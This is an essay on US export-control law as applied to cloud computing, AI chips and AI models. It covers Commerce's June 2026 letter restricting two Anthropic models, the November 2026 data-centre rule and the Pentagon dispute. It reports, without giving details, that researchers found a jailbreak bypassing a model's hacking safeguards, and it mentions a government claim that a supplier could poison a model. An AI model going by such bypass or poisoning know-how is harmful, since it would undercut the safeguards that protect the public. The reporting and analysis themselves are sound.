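In January 2011 BIS told another enquirer that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, since the provider is not the exporter of that data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the two opinions make cloud users responsible for compliance. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) argued that the reasoning fit poorly with ordinary export law and that BIS's second battle with the cloud had again produced "no clear victor".

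The third enquirer wrote in September 2014 about online shops where customers run software on the seller's servers instead of downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded, "consistent with" the 2009 letter, that this does not export the software. Foreign government customers could therefore use certain encryption programs on American servers without a licence, although sending them a copy might have required one.

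### From three letters to an industry's rule

Each letter applied only to the facts in the enquiry, and the 2009 letter warned that any difference in the facts might change the answer. Lawyers nonetheless read the letters as general law. Within weeks of the 2014 opinion, the lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that it "completes the picture" of how companies could provide cloud services abroad without export licences.

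Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export. In 2016 BIS amended its regulations so that storing properly encrypted technical data on foreign servers is usually not an export. That formal rule dealt with customers who put their own data in the cloud, and the position on renting computing power still rested on the letters.

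Few people outside the industry objected to BIS's position on cloud computing until the agency began restricting AI chips in 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in a data centre in another country. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Wise warned that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies had built around BIS's position for nearly twenty years.

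The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences when a foreign person remotely uses a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would decide which items and customers to cover. The Senate version gives examples of such uses, including training AI models that could help design weapons of mass destruction.

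Supporters of the bill described BIS's old answer as a limit on the agency's powers. Senator Dave McCormick said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to advanced chips. The 2009 letter did not establish such a limit, because it only interpreted regulations that BIS had written and could amend. The 2018 Act gives McCormick's view more support. It defines an export as shipping or transmitting an item out of the country, or releasing technology to a foreign person inside it, and a customer who rents remote access to a chip in Malaysia does not receive the chip or its design.

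### The letters to Nvidia

BIS's individual rulings on chips lasted a much shorter time. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors that it could lose about $400 million in sales that quarter. AMD, its main American competitor, received a similar notice. Within days BIS allowed Nvidia to continue developing the H100 in China.

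Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued general rules covering any chip above set performance limits, as K&L Gates' *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) describes. The letters were a stopgap while officials finished the rules.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that stayed within the new limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover them, and officials told Nvidia that the change applied to its chips immediately instead of after the 30 days the rule allowed. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

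On 9 April 2025 BIS informed Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The H20 complied with the published limits, and Nvidia had already built up stock for Chinese customers. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Nvidia's reliance on the published limits might have helped its case under *Bell Aerospace*, but the 2018 Act largely rules out that kind of review.

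The government reversed itself in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Nvidia still needed licences, but officials promised to grant them. In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold hardly any.

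Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned most of the policy into a published rule the next month. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such licences, but would now consider each application on its merits. An exporter's sales to China may not exceed half the volume it sells in the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must guard against unauthorised remote access. A separate proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States.

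### A formal rule that nobody enforced

BIS was also changing its general rules. A week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different limits. The rule also added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights.

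In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. Although the rule had been formally published and its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, it had no effect. Cloud companies instead followed three letters that did not formally bind them.

Because the Diffusion Rule had also restated some older requirements, companies were unsure which of those still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country. A Chinese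 company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from somebody else's data centre.

### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS moved against that practice on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the 2018 Act as its authority for skipping advance notice.

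The rule's timing was partly due to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the firm was under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary had publicly accused Commerce of acting too late. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

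BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports.
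- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is outside the controls.
- The AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, formally disappears.

For the restriction on data centres, a large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

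The restriction also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips, because the regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer that may need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers it contestable whether some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are correct.

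### Do the old opinions survive?

The new rule regulates the shipment of a chip, or a later change in its use, and whether a licence is required depends on who will rent the chip. It does not classify the rental itself as an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

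The examples below assume the provider has no reason to suspect a weapons or military use, which could require a licence before and after the change.

| What a Chinese company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 500 H100s in Norway | No licence | No licence, because the total is under the threshold |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to train a chatbot | No licence | Licence needed to ship the chips for this use, or to switch them to it |
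| Rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to recommend products to shoppers | No licence | No licence, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia to train a chatbot | No licence | Apparently still no licence, because the chips never leave the United States |
| Uses ordinary office software on an American server | No licence | No licence |

The Virginia example follows from the wording of the new restriction, which applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's summary also refers to overseas data centres. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it covers items in the United States as well as abroad, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

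The 2009 assurance that providers need not ask about nationality has lost most of its practical value for operators of large AI data centres, who now have to find out where their customers and those customers' parent companies are headquartered. A small software company can still rely on the assurance.

### Why the cloud opinions outlasted the chip letters

Almost 18 years and four changes of president passed before BIS seriously narrowed the 2009 opinion. Its survival is weak evidence that it was legally right, because a company that learns it needs no licence does not sue, and its competitors had little reason to sue when they had the same freedom.

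The August 2022 letter to Nvidia lasted six weeks as a separate measure before general rules preserved its substance. The H20 letter lasted about three months before the government changed its mind about granting licences. That letter was easier to reverse than a general rule with many supporters and opponents, because its cost fell mainly on one company with access to the president. BIS can also use a letter to do things that would be awkward in a published rule, such as restricting a chip that meets BIS's own published limits. Another export letter took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

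Later decision-makers built on BIS's answer on cloud computing. The 2014 opinion cited the 2009 one, and the House started from BIS's interpretation when it voted for a new law. That interpretation was a natural reading of the regulations, since a customer who rents computing power receives no item. But the old condition on remote use of exported computers suggests that BIS could have controlled access from the start, at least for customers who use identifiable machines.

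Reliance probably explains most of the difference. Nvidia could redesign a chip within months, at great expense, and its customers could buy something else. Online software companies had for years based their contracts, customer checks and staffing on the idea that remote use is not an export. If BIS withdrew the opinions altogether, all these companies might have to check users around the world, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. The November rule avoids that burden by applying only at the equivalent of several hundred advanced chips or more and by exempting recommender systems.

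## The June 2026 export letter that took two Anthropic models offline

BIS's letters to Nvidia covered chips that the company shipped abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the same kind of letter about AI models that stay on their developer's servers and that customers use over the internet. The developer, Anthropic, could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off two models for everybody. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

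### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking). Anthropic had tested these safeguards with the American government beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

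Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to export either model or give a foreign national access to it, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

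Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), whose writers had sued the government over the letter. The company cut off American users too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after that. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he had decided the safeguards were good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government now knew who would be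 using it.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Lutnick wrote in his last letter that Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define either condition.

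Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail about what the company had agreed to do:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests;
- investigate serious ways round its safeguards quickly, tell officials about them, and let the government test the fixes;
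- set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research;
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain how they might do so or what they would use the models for. Officials were more specific in conversation with Anthropic, saying they believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting Fable 5 to do what its safeguards should have prevented.

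David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the decision. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it sent the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

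Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, described the results as a small number of minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow problems, nearly all new releases would stop.

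Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. By the company's figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's. Commerce has not published an evaluation that contradicts that claim. Anthropic also reported that Commerce's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weak.

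The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic describes the underlying model as exceptionally capable at hacking and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who hears of a small gap in the safeguards three days after release can't know at once whether a larger one exists. That uncertainty would justify a short pause for testing, but it does not explain why the pause applied to Mythos 5, which was never open to the public and did not depend on Fable 5's safeguards.

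It also doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so many people suspected a grudge. The evidence for one is circumstantial, and the quick settlement counts somewhat against it.

### Is a model "technology"?

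Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. No court has decided whether either provision allowed the letter.

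Section 744.22(b) applies only to an "item subject to" the regulations, meaning a commodity, software or technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use such an item. A model's weights fit that definition reasonably well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

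Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The firm also notes that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use requires the models.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's full text was public, suggested a way to fill that gap. If Fable 5 gave someone information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that information could itself count as technology. Sending it to a foreign user would then be an export, even though the model never left Anthropic's servers. This theory may be right for some answers, but most chatbot users ask about other things, so it supports a licence requirement for particular kinds of output better than one for the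 whole model.

### Is using a model a "release"?

Commerce also had to show that a foreign user's access counts as an export. Under the export regulations, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the country. A deemed export inside the United States requires a release of technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. The regulations limit "release" to inspection that reveals the technology or source code and to spoken or written exchanges of it.

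*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, applies these definitions to an ordinary user, who types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. For years it had also advised cloud companies that remote use of their computers is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

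The essay considers that Commerce might respond by pointing to "distillation", in which developers sometimes send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access to the answers starts to look like access to the model.

The essay replies by comparing distillation with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of laborious copying therefore does not turn access into a release. This argument is strong for ordinary users. Commerce would have a better case against someone who sends millions of questions in order to copy a model,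 but a rule aimed at copying would restrict only that kind of bulk use.

Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use alone is an export. He pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally covered remote access. But he thought the order had a plausible legal framework, partly because BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without first asking for public comment. He thought a ban on all foreign access might be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed on the factual question of whether the filters could.

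The legal strength of the letter therefore depends on what it controlled:

| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | How well the rules support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Fairly well, because the weights are probably technology and showing them to someone can be a release |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if Commerce names the controlled item that each kind of answer would help to build or use |
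| Any use of the model | Every foreign user, for any purpose | Poorly, because users receive answers and not the model |

The letter covered all three, but its legal basis was strongest for a restriction that would have done little to stop hackers. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could keep out the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. They were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

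### Why a rule about a few countries applied to everyone

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence agencies in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in countries under heavier American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick also used it to restrict access for Canadians, Germans and Japanese people.

There is a respectable argument for doing so. Under paragraph (b), the danger has to involve one of the named countries, but the export itself can go elsewhere. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account from Canada under a false name, so blocking accounts in Russia would achieve little. BIS uses similar reasoning when it restricts chip sales to other countries because smugglers might send the chips on to China.

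The wording is still a problem for Commerce because paragraph (b) refers to "specific exports", and a ban on every foreign person in the world is hard to describe as specific. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence use some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Applications under section 744.22 also start from a presumption of denial, so on paper a hospital in Toronto faced a presumption designed for Russian military intelligence.

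The 2018 Act's interim controls, under section 4817, aren't limited to particular countries. The section expressly allows the Commerce Secretary to impose them by informing one person that a licence is required, but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, to identify the technology together through a process that includes a public comment period.

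That did not happen before 12 June. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because BIS follows a different process for such letters than for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer works for section 744.22, but section 4817 has its own process. Commerce could argue that "interim" controls are meant for the period before that process is complete, but the term more naturally refers to controls that fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation for it.

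Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using it to control anything that the emergency powers law protects, including "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this limit. That is true of the regulations generally, but Congress wrote the limit into section 4817. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

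Anthropic might have relied on a separate exemption for software that is already widely available, a defence the Harvard essay calls plausible. But claiming that it had distributed Fable 5 to the public would have weakened its better argument, that users never receive the model.

Commerce's authority looks weak for the most important part of the order, the ban on foreign customers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have defined the model capabilities that concerned it and published a control in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. That would have taken longer than a letter, but every developer would have known which models the control covered.

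### Security experts, Congress and a customer object

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director asking them to lift the restrictions. Their support matters because they work in the field the export letter was meant to protect, though they also had some stake in the outcome, since security firms use such models. The loss of access had also weakened American allies' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

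Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, lists them in full. The members asked which laws he relied on, what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade officials to lift the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June.

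Lutnick eased the restrictions that day but left much unexplained. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that officials had evaluated the risk of the model's spread. When members asked who had done the analysis, he referred to CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Justice Jackson objected to *Chenery* on similar grounds in 1947, though the SEC had published its reasons in that case.

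The only known lawsuit over the letter came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

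Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him in the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The argument was sensible because it is one of the few the 2018 Act still allows against an export decision. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would also have to decide for themselves what "release" and "technology" mean in the statute.

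No judge ruled on those questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, never sued over the letter and called the episode a misunderstanding. Negotiating probably got its models back online faster than a lawsuit would have.

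### OpenAI's next release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced a new generation of models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. It called this a short-term step before wider release in the following weeks, and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

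As far as is known, OpenAI had received no export letter. It might have staged its release even without the Anthropic affair, because an executive order of 2 June had already proposed that developers voluntarily give the government early access and agree on trusted partners. Staged release also predated the letter, since Anthropic had chosen to limit its Mythos models to selected organisations before Lutnick intervened.

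The letter made government requests harder for developers to refuse. A congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that the industry had now seen that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignored the order's process. A developer that hears this a month after a competitor lost its two best models overnight has good reason to treat the scheme as compulsory.

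When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls were gone, it said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence for any of them.

To avoid similar disputes, the company also proposed a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating depends on how much the technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first factor if weaker models really could do the same. Officials are not bound by a scale that the companies wrote, but it would give both sides specific criteria to debate.

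In response, the law firm Spencer Fane advised companies that build products on AI models to ask their suppliers to promise that no export letter is pending, give prompt notice if one arrives, and have a replacement model ready. Suppliers may refuse these terms, but those that accept will have contracts that account for the risk of another letter.

### What remained after 18 days

Commerce is not publicly known to have sent another developer a similar letter, and it has not disowned the legal theory behind this one. An unreported letter is possible, though a shutdown on the scale of Fable 5's would be hard to hide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that letters of this kind often come before public restrictions, as the first Nvidia letter did. No general rule followed the Anthropic letter.

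BIS's November rule on overseas data centres was more cautious than the June letter, since it does not treat renting computing power as an export. The letter assumed that using a model remotely already counts as an export. If it does, it is hard to see why remotely using the chips that run the model does not, and BIS has not explained the difference.

Little therefore prevents the government from dropping the theory behind the letter. The officials who adopted the theory withdrew the restriction themselves, no judge has approved the theory, and no business depends on it. The statute did not clearly support it either, since BIS had told cloud companies the opposite for years and the House voted for a new law on the assumption that BIS lacked this power. A later Commerce Secretary could abandon the theory without upsetting anyone, but could also revive it, since Lutnick explicitly reserved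 the option to use it against Anthropic again.

The practice of showing new models to the government and releasing them first to approved partners is more likely to last. Two of the leading American developers adopted it within weeks of each other, and it suits them in some ways. Early testing may catch a dangerous flaw before the public does, and a company that has cooperated can point to that if something later goes wrong. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for the tests. So far the practice has mostly delayed sales of a new model by a few weeks, which is a much smaller burden on developers than having to switch one off.

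## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

When the June export letter arrived, Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for more than three months. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials use this designation to keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems when they fear someone could tamper with its products. It also stops other contractors from using the supplier in their work on those systems.

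### Two laws written with saboteurs in mind

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and the newer Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the Supply Chain Act). Congress passed section 3252 because it worried that global trade in computer equipment exposed military networks to attack. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying that section, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

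Under both laws, an official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The differences between them shaped the court cases:

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The heads of federal agencies |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
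| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Must the supplier get a hearing first? | The statute does not require one | Yes, unless national security is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

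### From a contract term to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining limits and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

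Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide borderline cases. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Hegseth called this kind of control a "veto power" over military operations.

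On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business that worked with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed the formal determination under both statutes.

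Neither statute supported a ban that broad. A designation can keep Claude out of a contractor's work on military systems, but it cannot stop the contractor from using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll. Even so, several agencies cut off access within hours of the announcements, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

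### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under the Supply Chain Act. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the announcements and the section 3252 designation. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction temporarily suspending them all. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her calling the government's reading of the statute an "Orwellian notion".

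On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The judge relied partly on a four-page memo by Michael explaining the security risk, which he said had grown when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the two usage limits in the two years they had been in place.

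The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Judge Lin held that it had not shown this. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Lin thought this email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

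She also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic, because she read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

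The government's security argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, the lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like physical hardware.

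Like the FDA with medical chatbots, the Pentagon can't test every possible exchange with an AI model, so it has to trust the people who trained it. That is a real problem for a military buyer, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. Its remaining argument was that it trusted Anthropic less than the company's competitors, mostly because of how Anthropic had behaved in the dispute.

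Judge Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The Pentagon could still end the relationship through ordinary procurement, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Supply Chain Act designation during the case, although it called the questions "novel and difficult", according to the text published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For the next few months Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies.

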